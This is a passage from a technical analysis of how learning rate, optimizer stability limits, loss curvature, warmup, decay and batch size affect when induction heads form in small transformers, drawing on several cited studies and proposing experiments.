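If tiny gradients keep a model on the plateau, a higher learning rate should get it off sooner, but the curvature of the loss limits how high the rate can go. Where the loss curves sharply, a large step overshoots the minimum and can end at a higher loss than before. This limit changes as the induction head forms.

### The stability limit

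For the quadratic loss $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, the gradient is $\lambda x$, and gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t.$$

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if $1-\eta\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\eta\lambda<2$. With $\lambda=10$, the limit is a learning rate of 0.2. Starting from $x=1$, rates just below and just above it give:

| Learning rate | First three updates | After 50 updates |
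|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | −0.90, 0.81, −0.73 | 0.005 |
| 0.21 | −1.10, 1.21, −1.33 | 117 |

A network's loss is approximately quadratic near its current weights, and the eigenvalues of the Hessian take the place of $\lambda$. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and its direction is the first to become unstable as the learning rate rises. With SGD, the sharpness therefore limits the learning rate for every weight, including the query and key weights of a future induction head. Directions that curve downwards, along which a model leaves a saddle, impose no such limit.

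Adam's limit is higher because it averages gradients. At the limit, each update moves $x$ to the other side of the minimum, so the gradient changes sign every time. Averaging shrinks this alternating gradient by a factor of $(1+\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1)$, which is 19 at $\beta_1=0.9$, so the limit rises from 2 to 38. Averaging does not shrink a steady gradient, so it does not slow movement in a consistent direction.

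Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so its limit applies to the preconditioned Hessian,

$$G = P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}, \qquad P=\operatorname{diag}\!\left(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon\right).$$

The preconditioned Hessian $G$ is the Hessian after rescaling the weights to absorb Adam's division by each weight's typical gradient size. If a weight has a second derivative of 5 and a typical gradient of 0.01, its preconditioned curvature is 500. Adam is stable when $\eta\,\lambda_{\max}(G)<38$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_{\max}(G)$, the largest eigenvalue of $G$, is the preconditioned sharpness. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam is therefore stable while the preconditioned sharpness is below 38,000.

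AdamW's limit is almost the same. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives it as $38(1-\eta\lambda/2)/\eta$, where $\lambda$ is now the weight decay. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, weight decay lowers the limit by 0.005%. If weight decay changes when an induction head forms, it almost certainly does so by some means other than lowering this limit.

### Training at the edge of stability

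Networks often train right at this limit, a regime called the edge of stability. Under gradient descent on the whole dataset, the sharpness tends to rise (progressive sharpening) until it reaches about $2/\eta$, and then it stays there. The weights oscillate along the sharpest direction, but the loss continues to fall over longer periods, so reaching the limit does not mean that training fails.

*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports the same behaviour for Adam, again using the whole dataset for each update. The preconditioned sharpness settled at about $38/\eta$, but the ordinary sharpness usually kept rising. Unlike gradient descent at the edge of stability, Adam can enter regions of higher curvature because its divisor adapts. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that this ability, together with the higher curvature limit from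 averaging gradients, may explain why Adam tolerates a wide range of settings.

This suggests one way SGD could fail to form an induction head. If every route to the head passes through a region of high curvature, SGD would need a learning rate low enough to enter it, and that rate might be too low to leave the plateau in a reasonable time.

### Curvature after the plateau

Zucchet and colleagues tracked the Hessian of their model, which has one weight $w$ and one attention score $a$, throughout training. The values below were calculated along the gradient-flow path for a context of 512 and a dimension of 64. They include a factor of $A(1-A)$, where $A$ is the attention on the useful token, that is missing from the paper's formula for the second derivative in $a$.

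| Attention on the useful token | Fall in the loss | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest eigenvalue | Stability limit for the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (start) | 0% | 0.00026 | −0.00023 | 7,700 |
| 10% | 7% | 0.004 | −0.028 | 480 |
| 30% | 24% | 0.012 | −0.034 | 160 |
| 50% | 42% | 0.026 | −0.008 | 76 |
| 72% | 63% | 0.042 | 0.007 | 47 |
| 90% | 89% | 0.024 | 0.011 | 85 |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 0.016 | almost 0 | 128 |

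The sharpness rises about 160-fold from the start to its peak, then falls by more than half. By the end the softmax is saturated, so changing the score hardly changes the attention. When the attention $A$ is 99.9%, the second derivative with respect to the score is about $(1-A)^2$, or one millionth. The paper's formula gives 0.001, which is too high because it omits a factor of about $1-A$.

Based on curvature alone, the learning rate could be several thousand on the plateau, and the model would leave the plateau in one or two updates. But the model could not converge at that rate, because the limit at the solution is about 130. At a learning rate of 100, the model takes more than 50 updates to leave the plateau.

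Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the transition determines the highest usable learning rate. In the two-number model, however, the lasting limit comes from the curvature at the solution, and exceeding the limit briefly during the transition does no harm. Gradient descent at a learning rate of 100 still reaches the solution, although the limit at peak curvature is 47. Attention rises from 10% to 90% in about 80 units of time, and a single update at that rate covers 100, so an oscillation has no time to build up.

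Longer contexts make the mismatch worse. With a context eight times as long, the plateau lasts about eight times as long, but the peak sharpness rises only from 0.042 to about 0.045. Raising the learning rate eightfold to compensate would soon push it past the later limits. Petrov and colleagues suggest that very long sequences may reduce the curvature of attention, because some terms in their upper bounds shrink with the cube of the length. In the two-number model, a longer context reduces the curvature only while attention is still spread out.

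These limits are much too high to explain the learning rates used in practice. Zucchet and colleagues chose a rate of 0.005 for SGD, which is thousands of times below the lowest limit in the table. If curvature prevented a higher rate, that curvature probably came from something the two-number model leaves out, such as separate query and key weights or the variation between batches.

Adam is even further below its stability limit in this model. Halfway through the transition, the gradients and the curvature are both large, so if Adam's divisor matches the current gradient, the preconditioned sharpness is below 1, compared with a limit of 38,000 at a learning rate of 0.001.

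The divisor can lag behind changes in the gradient, though, because it averages over many past updates. If a weight's gradient jumps from almost zero to a constant value, Adam's step peaks at about 6.6 times the learning rate after about 12 updates at $\beta_2=0.999$. At $\beta_2=0.95$, the peak is only about 10% above the learning rate. A sudden transition could therefore cause oversized steps even when the curvature is harmless, and changing $\beta_2$ would test for this.

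### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the best-documented measurements of the loss landscape as induction heads form. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they trained a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million weights and estimated its local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout training. The LLC reflects how many ways the weights can change without affecting the loss, rather than how sharp the loss landscape is.

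Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $t$ of the minimum. The LLC describes how quickly this volume shrinks as the tolerance $t$ becomes stricter:

$$\text{LLC} = -\lim_{t\to0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

For one weight with loss $cx^2$, the range of $x$ that keeps the loss below $t$ has a width proportional to $\sqrt{t/c}$. Halving $t$ divides this width by $2^{1/2}$, so the weight contributes ½ to the local learning coefficient (LLC). A weight with loss $cx^4$ contributes ¼, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. The constant $c$ doesn't affect these contributions, so making the loss a hundred times sharper leaves the LLC unchanged. The LLC therefore can't indicate how high the learning rate can go.

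To estimate it, Hoogland and colleagues started from a checkpoint and took small, noisy gradient steps while a penalty kept the weights nearby. The more the average loss rose above the checkpoint's loss, the higher the estimate. They ran 20 such chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. They then divided training into stages at the points where the LLC levelled off:

| Updates | What the model learned | Change in loss | Change in LLC |
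|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Common pairs of tokens | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 900–6,500 | Longer common sequences | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| 17,000–50,000 | No clear new structure | −0.34 | +1.77 |

During the induction stage, the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rose and in-context learning improved. The LLC increased by 8.62, about as much as it would if 17 more weights began to affect the loss quadratically. The LLC had fallen slightly during the preceding stage, which Hoogland and colleagues think may reflect interaction between heads. Four more runs with different random seeds went through the same first four stages.

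The overall loss did not stall before the induction heads formed. It fell by about 0.09 per thousand updates in the previous-token stage and by about 0.05 per thousand in the induction stage. A language model learns many things at once, so progress on other patterns can hide a plateau in one circuit. The heads that would become the previous-token and induction heads had already started to work together in the second stage, before their attention patterns clearly changed.

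The previous-token heads also formed first, whereas in the three-number model of an induction head they form last. One likely reason is that attending to the previous token also helps predict common sequences, so in real text these heads receive a useful gradient before any induction head exists.

The LLC estimates are less reliable than the scores. The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is rarely at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates when the penalty was strong enough, but they have no theory that explains why.

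### Hessian measurements on induction heads

In a follow-up study of the same kind of model, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) also measured the Hessian. They estimated an LLC for each head by varying only that head's weights. The heads' LLC curves were similar at first and then separated by function. Induction heads ended with lower LLCs than the heads that had memorised many common sequences, which is consistent with induction heads following a simple rule.

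They also estimated the trace of the Hessian $H$, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. If $z$ is a random vector with entries of 1 and −1, $z^\top Hz$ equals the trace on average, so the trace can be estimated without computing the full matrix. The trend in the whole model's trace changed between the previous-token stage and the induction stage. The trace continued to rise after the induction stage, when the LLC had almost levelled off.

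The traces of individual heads were less clear. The previous-token heads' traces stayed on a noisy plateau until their connection with the induction heads was strongest. One induction head's trace had a distinct late peak, but the other's looked much like those of the memorising heads. Wang and colleagues warn that some of these peaks could be artefacts of an unstable estimate.

A trace cannot show whether training is near the stability limit, because it adds up all the eigenvalues, and negative ones cancel positive ones. Wang and colleagues give only one figure for sharpness, a maximum of about 5,000 over the whole of training, though it was lower early on. At that sharpness, SGD without momentum would need a learning rate below 0.0004. But they do not say when the maximum occurred, and they did not measure the preconditioned sharpness, which determines Adam's limit.

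The clearest parallel with the two-number model comes from a different task. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small transformer to infer a linear function from examples in its context. Its in-context learning appeared in a stage from update 1,000 to 40,000. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues rose until about update 20,000, then began to fall while the LLC kept rising. This mid-stage peak in curvature resembles the predicted path, but the researchers do not connect it to a particular attention pattern.

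### Tracking sharpness in large models

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store. But the product of the Hessian $H$ and a vector $z$ can be computed without storing $H$, because $Hz$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction $z$. This takes about as much computation as two backward passes, each of which produces a gradient. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian and rescales it, until it points along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value.

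Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, made this fast enough to run during training. Because the sharpest direction changes slowly, they start each search from the direction found at the previous update instead of a random one. This takes fewer than five products per update, and the method also works for the preconditioned Hessian. In transformers with billions of weights, sudden jumps in the loss coincided with jumps in preconditioned sharpness, mostly during warmup. The sharpness increased with depth.

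Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which can be negative while an induction head is forming. In the two-number model at 10% attention, the eigenvalues are 0.004 and −0.028, so the method would find the negative one, which does not limit the learning rate. Near the start, the two are almost equal in absolute value, so the method would converge slowly. Researchers using it on a plateau would need to check the eigenvalue's sign and, if it is negative, search separately for the largest positive one.

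Critical sharpness, used in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), is an alternative that takes less compute. It needs fewer than ten forward passes, in which the model computes only its predictions and loss. The paper used it to demonstrate progressive sharpening in models with 7 billion weights.

Studies disagree about how sharpness changes early in language-model training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that sharpness starts extremely high and then falls, the opposite of progressive sharpening, while Wang and colleagues found smaller eigenvalues early on. The models differ in size and architecture, so both results may be correct. Until someone measures sharpness and prefix matching in the same run, it will remain unclear whether induction heads usually form while sharpness is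 rising or falling.

Because sharpness is high early in training, a flat loss curve can mean that the learning rate is too high. The same paper finds that a high peak learning rate without enough warmup causes both loss spikes and plateaus. When a plateau has this cause, raising the learning rate further would delay the induction head.

### Does the stability limit block induction heads?

Nobody has shown that curvature limits the learning rate while an induction head forms. The studies of induction heads did not compare the preconditioned sharpness with the stability limit, and the studies that tracked sharpness in large models did not score attention heads. The limit could plausibly prevent a head from forming at a high learning rate, but other causes would produce the same observed failure.

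A saturated softmax can also keep a head from learning. If a large step puts 99.9% of a head's attention on the wrong token, the gradient that could correct it almost disappears. The head can then remain stuck even when curvature is low and training is stable. Another possible cause is the lag in Adam's divisor, though a lower $\beta_2$ would largely remove that lag. An early instability elsewhere in the network could also damage the embeddings or the previous-token head before the induction head starts to form.

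A convincing test would start with a learning rate at which the head reliably fails to form. Researchers would save a checkpoint just before the prefix-matching score rises in successful runs, and from there track $\lambda_{\max}(G)$, the largest positive eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian. If instability prevents the head from forming, $\eta\,\lambda_{\max}(G)$ should exceed 38 as attention begins to rise. Lowering the learning rate for just that period should then let the head form, while lowering it for the same number of updates earlier on the plateau should not help. If the head still fails to form when the product stays well below 38, the cause must be something else.

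## Learning rate, warmup and decay in experiments

Qu and Liu appear to have published the only learning-rate sweep that records whether induction heads form. They tried three learning rates, and an induction head formed at only one, and only with a short warmup. The result comes from one small model, and induction heads have formed without warmup elsewhere.

### A sweep on web text

Qu and Liu's model has two layers, each with 12 attention heads and a feed-forward part. It uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings. They trained it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, because the heads they had obtained from synthetic data rarely worked on repeated random sequences. Most runs stopped at an accumulated learning rate of about 3:

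| Learning rate | Updates | Constant from the start | After 100 updates of warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6\times10^{-5}$ | 50,000 | No head | No head |
| $6\times10^{-4}$ | 5,000 | No head | Head |
| $6\times10^{-3}$ | 500 | No head | No head, even after 5,000 updates |

Of the warmup lengths tried at $6\times10^{-4}$, 100 updates produced the induction head soonest. This warmup lowers the accumulated learning rate by only 1%, so under gradient flow the runs with and without it would be almost identical. Warmup must therefore have affected something other than the amount of training.

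Qu and Liu report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so a setting near the boundary between success and failure could have gone either way by chance. Their score also has a high chance level of about 0.1, probably because one in ten positions in the test sequence holds the expected token. Taking the best of 24 heads raises the chance level further, so a weak induction head could easily go unnoticed. Conversely, a head that always attended nine positions back would get a perfect score without matching any tokens, because the test sequence repeats every ten tokens.

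### How warmup permits a higher rate

The best-supported explanation of warmup is that it moves the network to a flatter region of the loss, where a higher learning rate is stable. Kalra and Barkeshli tested this in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024), using image networks and small transformers and varying the peak rate and the warmup length separately.

When the learning rate exceeds the stability limit, the loss rises and the weights move away from the current sharp region. If the excess is small, they reach a flatter region, where the limit is higher, and the loss falls again, but a large excess makes training fail. Warmup raises the rate gradually, so the network can go through several small disturbances instead of one large one. A longer warmup also gives the sharpness more time to fall by itself in networks where it tends to do so early in training.

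Standard transformers have normalisation layers and start in a fairly flat region of the loss, so warmup should help them little under SGD. Adam's largest stable learning rate depends instead on the preconditioned sharpness, which can be high at the start even when the ordinary sharpness is low. In small image networks, Kalra and Barkeshli measured an initial preconditioned sharpness of about $10^5$ or $10^6$, depending on how they scaled the weights and learning rates.

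Nobody has measured the starting value in Qu and Liu's model. If it was in the same range, and if they used Adam's usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9, their learning rates compare with it as follows:

| Learning rate | Limit on preconditioned sharpness | Start at $10^5$ | Start at $10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6\times10^{-5}$ | 630,000 | Stable | Unstable |
| $6\times10^{-4}$ | 63,000 | Unstable | Unstable |
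| $6\times10^{-3}$ | 6,300 | Unstable | Unstable |

This would explain why the middle rate needed warmup. With 100 updates of warmup, the first update uses a rate of only $6\times10^{-6}$, which is stable even at a preconditioned sharpness of 6 million. It would also explain why the same warmup was not enough for the highest rate, $6\times10^{-3}$. In that run, the rate reaches $6\times10^{-4}$ after ten updates, and by update 100 the preconditioned sharpness has to be below 6,300 for training to be stable.

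An early instability can also do lasting damage under Adam. In Kalra and Barkeshli's failed Adam runs, the loss stayed close to its starting value rather than diverging. Often some layers or blocks had begun to output zero, which left almost no gradient to restore them. If this happened to the attention in either layer of a two-layer transformer, an induction head could not form. Qu and Liu's failed runs may have had this problem, but checking would require measuring the size of each layer's output.

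Adam's running average can also prolong the effect of a brief instability. Suppose a weight's gradient becomes 100 times larger for one update and then returns to normal. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the divisor more than triples and is still about twice its normal size 1,000 updates later. With $\beta_2=0.95$, the divisor grows to 22 times its normal size but returns to normal within 200 updates. NanoGPT, the training code that Qu and Liu adapted, uses 0.95 by default. If they kept that value, a single early spike could not explain why no induction head had formed after 5,000 updates.

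### Adam's unreliable early estimates

Liu and colleagues (2020) offered a rival explanation for why warmup helps. They argued that Adam's early estimates of gradient size vary too much because they come from very few batches, and that warmup keeps the steps small until the estimates are based on enough gradients.

The early steps are indeed larger than later ones when noise dominates. The first step has the full size $\eta$, but later the random gradients partly cancel in Adam's average. If they are independent with mean zero, the typical step shrinks to

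$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}},$$

or $0.23\,\eta$ at $\beta_1=0.9$. Without warmup, the first steps of such a weight are therefore about four times as large as its later ones.

Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments count against this as the main reason for warmup. The preconditioned sharpness also started high when they computed every gradient from the whole dataset, which removes the sampling noise. They then changed the starting value of Adam's running average $v$ from zero to the square of the first gradient. This has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by

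$$\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$$

at update $t$. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the factor is 3% at the first update, 31% at update 100 and 80% at update 1,000. The change lowered the initial preconditioned sharpness and let training succeed at higher rates.

That result alone fits either account, because the change works like a built-in warmup. But starting $v$ at random values of the same overall size also improved performance. Random values contain no information about the gradients of individual weights, so better estimates cannot have caused this improvement.

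These experiments measured loss and accuracy, so early noise could still matter for induction heads in particular. Using very large batches for the first 100 updates would help to show whether sampling noise or high initial curvature prevents the head from forming. Large early batches should make warmup unnecessary if the cause is noise, but not if it is curvature.

### The failure at the lowest rate

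Neither account explains why no head formed at $6\times10^{-5}$. Training is least likely to be unstable at this rate, and adding warmup did not help. Training also lasted 50,000 updates, ten times as long as in the successful run.

The slower run may have failed because it trained too little. Both runs ended at the same accumulated learning rate, so if the head in the successful run appeared just before the end, the slower run may have needed only slightly longer. Weight decay is a less likely cause. Its total effect depends on the accumulated learning rate, so the same setting would have shrunk the weights by almost the same fraction in both runs.

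Random movement could also have contributed. If the noise in each update is independent, random movement grows roughly as $\eta\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ updates. At the same accumulated learning rate, it is therefore about three times smaller at $6\times10^{-5}$ than at $6\times10^{-4}$. If noise helps the weights leave the plateau, the slower run would need a larger accumulated learning rate to form a head. Continuing that run to 100,000 or 200,000 updates would show whether the head forms late or not at all.

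### Induction heads at a constant rate

The associative-recall experiments of Zucchet and colleagues show that induction heads can form without warmup. They trained four-layer transformers with Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0001, using batches of 32 sequences and three random seeds. They tracked attention patterns during training on a task with 32 pairs drawn from 256 possible tokens. The third layer learned to copy each item into the position of its label, and the fourth learned to find the matching item and attend to its label.

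Zucchet and colleagues' learning rate of 0.0001 lies between Qu and Liu's two lower rates, so the main differences between the experiments must be elsewhere. One is training length. The power law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted gives about 107,000 updates for this task, or an accumulated learning rate of nearly 11. Qu and Liu's stopping rule would have ended such a run at 30,000 updates, and they would have recorded no head.

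The two studies also tested the heads on different kinds of sequence. Zucchet and colleagues measured attention on the kind they used for training. Qu and Liu used repeated random sequences, on which the heads in their own models trained on synthetic data had usually done badly. The head in the associative-recall model might fail that test too, for example because it works only when items and labels alternate. In that case, the two results would not conflict.

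Depth may also matter, because a two-layer model has only one pair of layers in which it can build the circuit, while a four-layer model has six. The deeper model could therefore still form an induction head if an early instability made one of its layers unusable.

The task could also make a difference. Associative recall gives the model little to learn apart from the circuit, whereas a model trained on web text also learns common words and phrases. Large early steps on text could distort the embeddings that the induction head later needs for matching. Qu and Liu's shared embedding matrix might make this worse, because the output layer's large gradients for common tokens would also change the input embeddings.

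Swapping the learning rate schedules between the two models would help distinguish between some of these explanations. The associative-recall model could be trained at $6\times10^{-4}$ with and without warmup, and the text model at a constant $1\times10^{-4}$ for several hundred thousand updates. Both experiments would need to measure the same attention scores and use several random seeds.

When Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of pairs and the vocabulary size, they chose among learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001, and the larger tasks needed the lower ones. This is some evidence that a higher rate does not always produce the head sooner, even far below $6\times10^{-3}$. They published only the best time for each task, so the effect of the rate on a single task remains unknown.

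### Longer warmup for higher rates

Qu and Liu used the same 100-update warmup for every peak rate, but higher rates generally need longer warmups. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* found that in language models with 60 to 350 million parameters, the shortest warmup that avoided failure increased with the peak rate and model size and decreased with the batch size.

The best warmups were much longer than that minimum. In runs of 128,000 updates, the best peak rates were 0.004 or 0.005, with warmups of 30,000 to 50,000 updates. These rates are close to the 0.006 that failed for Qu and Liu. With warmup limited to 1,000 updates, high rates did worse or failed. Qu and Liu's result therefore rules out 0.006 only with a very short warmup.

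The paper explains the benefit with gradient descent on a quadratic loss. In a direction with curvature $h$, each update multiplies the remaining loss by

$$(1-\eta h)^2.$$

If $\eta h$ is 1.99 at the peak rate, each update removes only about 2% of the loss in the direction with curvature $h$. During warmup, the rate passes through much lower values, including $\eta h=1$, where a single update would remove all of it. Warmup can therefore remove errors that would last much longer at the peak rate. It only slows progress in directions with low curvature, so the best warmup length balances the two effects.

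The same model shows how quickly the necessary warmup grows above the stability limit. Let $\alpha=\eta h$ at the peak rate, so that the limit is 2. To keep the error in that direction from growing over the whole run, warmup must take up at least a fraction

$$\frac{\alpha\ln(\alpha-1)}{\alpha+\ln(\alpha-1)}$$

of training. At 5% above the limit, this is 9% of the run. At 25% above, it is 35%. Real networks can do better because their curvature changes during training, but the calculation shows why a warmup that suits one rate may be far too short for a slightly higher one.

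A long warmup could also help more simply, by letting the induction head form before the rate becomes high. With a peak of 0.004 and a warmup of 30,000 updates, the accumulated learning rate reaches 3 after about 6,700 updates. The head could form then, while the rate is still only 0.0009, not far above the one that worked for Qu and Liu.

Nobody has checked whether an induction head that has already formed survives such an increase. A direct test would be to train Qu and Liu's model at $6\times10^{-4}$ until the head forms, then raise the learning rate to $6\times10^{-3}$. If the head remains, the high rate prevents heads from forming but doesn't destroy existing ones. If it disappears, a longer warmup would only delay the failure.

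A linear warmup also delays progress by about half its own length. This may be why, at a learning rate of $6\times10^{-4}$, the induction head formed soonest with a fairly short warmup.

### When the head forms during warmup

In larger models, warmup can last so long that the induction head starts to form before the learning rate reaches its peak. This may have happened in the Pythia models, which trained for 143,000 updates. A 1% warmup would have lasted 1,430 updates.

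If that was their schedule, the accumulated learning rate at update $t$ of warmup equals

$$\frac{t^2}{2\times1{,}430}$$

updates at the peak rate.

The law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to batch size and context length predicts that the prefix-matching score starts to rise near update 390. By then, the learning rate would be 27% of its peak, and the model would have had the equivalent of 53 updates at the peak rate.

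Observed formation times are mostly later. Aoyama and Wilcox found that induction heads formed after 64 million to 2 billion tokens, but the earliest case was their own two-layer model, which used much smaller batches. In Pythia, they formed after 1 to 2 billion tokens, or about 500 to 1,000 updates. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models and found that induction heads appeared at around update 1,000. Xu found that induction and previous-token circuits formed within the first 0.3 to 2.1% of training in three models, which in Pythia would be about 430 to 3,000 updates. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* retrained small Pythia models with the original settings and found that the induction score jumped between updates 1,400 and 1,500.

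| Source of the date | Updates | Share of peak rate | Equivalent updates at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues' law | 390 | 27% | 53 |
| Aoyama and Wilcox, Pythia models only | 500–1,000 | 35–70% | 87–350 |
| *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* | about 1,000 | about 70% | about 350 |
| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | 1,400–1,500 | 98–100% | 685–785 |
| Xu's range, applied to Pythia | 430–3,000 | 30–100% | 65–2,285 |

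The dates may not conflict, because the law predicts the start of the rise and most of the other dates describe heads that have already appeared. But the choice of rule matters more during warmup, because the accumulated learning rate grows faster than the number of updates. Update 1,000 is 2.6 times as late as update 390, but the accumulated learning rate is almost seven times as high by then.

The predicted start for Pythia is surprisingly early, with an accumulated learning rate equivalent to only 53 updates at the peak rate. For the largest batch in Aoyama and colleagues' own experiments, with a context of 1,024 tokens, the same law predicts a start after about 780 updates, equivalent to about 670 at the peak rate, or about 13 times as many. Pythia processes four times as many tokens per update, which makes its gradients less noisy, but this would at most double Adam's average step and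 so cannot explain the whole difference. The law may put Pythia's start too early, the warmup may have been shorter than 1,430 updates, or accumulated learning rate may be a poor predictor under Adam.

Changing only the length of warmup would test that last possibility. For example, a head might appear at update 1,000 with a warmup of 1,430 updates. If its timing depends on the accumulated learning rate, it should appear at about update 1,410 when warmup is twice as long, and at about update 350 without warmup, provided training remains stable. If its timing depends only on the number of updates, it should appear at update 1,000 in every case.

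Comparing Pythia models of different sizes cannot replace this test, because developers usually give larger models lower peak learning rates. If Pythia's developers did so, finding that induction heads form at similar points in training across sizes could mean that the learning rate matters little, or that larger models need less accumulated learning rate to form them.

### Warmup and the bump in the loss

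Olsson and colleagues write in their main argument that the transition behind the bump in their loss curves did not appear to coincide with a scheduled change, although it overlapped with warmup in their small models.

These models used about 1.05 million tokens per update, so their warmup of 1.5 billion tokens lasted about 1,430 updates, the same number assumed for Pythia. At 1 billion tokens, near the start of the transition, the learning rate was about two-thirds of its peak. By 3 billion tokens, it had been at its peak for about 1,400 updates.

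Their other experiments are better evidence that warmup did not cause the bump by itself. With the same schedule, one-layer models had no bump, and two-layer models with the previous-token step built in improved at in-context learning earlier. If the end of warmup had triggered the transition, the change in architecture should not have moved it. The schedule could still have made the transition earlier or later in all the models, and only runs with different warmups could measure that effect.

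### Learning-rate decay

Decay after warmup made little difference in Qu and Liu's experiments. They added a cosine decay to runs of 5,000 updates with 100 updates of warmup. An induction head still formed with a peak learning rate of $6\times10^{-4}$ and still failed to form with a peak of $6\times10^{-3}$.

The strength of this evidence depends on how fast the learning rate fell. Qu and Liu write that decay hardly changed the accumulated learning rate, but a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak over the whole run would reduce it from 2.97 to 1.65. If decay hardly changed the total, the experiment barely tested its effect. If the rate did fall to a tenth of its peak over the run, the head needed an accumulated learning rate of at most 1.65 to form. Short training would then be a less likely explanation for the failure at $6\times10^{-5}$, because that run reached almost twice that accumulated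 rate.

The failed run with decay also does not show that a model cannot recover from a high learning rate. Even if the rate fell from $6\times10^{-3}$ to zero, it would be below $6\times10^{-4}$ for only about the last 1,000 updates. The learning rates over those updates would sum to about 0.2, which is probably too little for an induction head to form. A better test would lower the rate to $6\times10^{-4}$ and hold it there for at least 5,000 updates.

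In long training runs, the learning rate has hardly decayed when induction heads form. A cosine decay to zero lowers the rate by only 0.02% over its first 1% of steps and by 2.4% over its first 10%. Pythia's induction heads appeared within roughly the first 2% of training, so decay is very unlikely to have affected when they formed.

In short runs with large batches, though, the learning rate can fall considerably before an induction head starts to form. Aoyama and colleagues trained every model on 1 billion tokens with a peak rate of 0.0005, a warmup of 1% and cosine decay. With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the run has only about 1,900 updates. If the rate decays to zero, it is already about 35% below its peak at update 780, when their law predicts the head will start to form.

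Their warmup also takes fewer updates at larger batch sizes, from about 2,440 with 4 sequences per batch to 19 with 512. The peak learning rate is the same throughout, so these experiments do not test its effect. But the number of warmup updates could partly explain why induction heads form at different times in models with different batch sizes.

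## Batch size

With larger batches, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. In the main experiment, doubling the batch size cut the number of updates before induction heads formed by about 23% and raised the number of tokens by about 55%. The experiment used the same peak learning rate for every batch size, so these figures may not hold when developers raise the learning rate along with the batch size.

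### A formula for the emergence point

Aoyama and colleagues trained two series of two-layer models with 50 million parameters. In one series they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences, with a context of 1,024 tokens. In the other they varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens, with a batch size of 16. Every model trained on 1 billion tokens of web text, so increasing the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences reduced the number of updates from about 244,000 to about 1,900. They estimated when each induction head formed by fitting three connected lines to its prefix-matching score.

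Each increase in batch size made the head emerge after fewer updates. Counted in tokens, the order was reversed.

To turn this into a formula, they left out contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where no head had formed. They added 14 models with 125 or 350 million parameters and six Pythia models, for a total of 35. A linear regression on the logarithms gave

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

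where $U$ is the number of updates at emergence, $B$ the batch size and $C$ the context length. Each update uses $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens at emergence is

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

For 16 sequences of 64 tokens,

$$\ln U = 13.26 - 0.37\ln 16 - 0.62\ln 64 = 9.655,$$

which gives about 15,600 updates. At 1,024 tokens per update, that is 16 million tokens. For 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, $\ln U$ is 6.654, which gives about 780 updates and 407 million tokens. The second model needs 20 times fewer updates but 25 times as many tokens.

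The exponent of $B$ would be 0 if induction heads always formed after the same number of updates, and −1 if they always formed after the same number of tokens. Its 95% confidence interval is −0.45 to −0.29, so neither rule holds for these models.

The formula also suggests that a short run with large batches could end before an induction head forms. For batches of 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, it predicts emergence at about 975 million tokens, just before the end of a 1-billion-token run.

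### How good the fit is

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This figure overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers include the factor $BC$. In the six settings they repeated with three random seeds each, tokens per update correlate at 0.98 with tokens at emergence on a logarithmic scale, without any formula for $U$.

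Cross-validation on the number of updates is a better test. The researchers fitted the formula to 28 models, predicted the other seven, and repeated this until they had predicted every model once. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the held-out models. The test is still fairly easy to pass, because models of different sizes share the same settings. The six Pythia models, for example, all have the same batch size and context length, so when one was held out, the 28 usually included others with the same values.

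The two main series also varied only one setting at a time, so they give little evidence about whether batch size has the same effect with a context of 64 tokens as with 1,024.

The exponent also depends on the choice of score. For batch size, it is −0.37 with prefix matching and −0.38 with the head's copying, but −0.59 with the model's accuracy on repeated sequences.

### Model size

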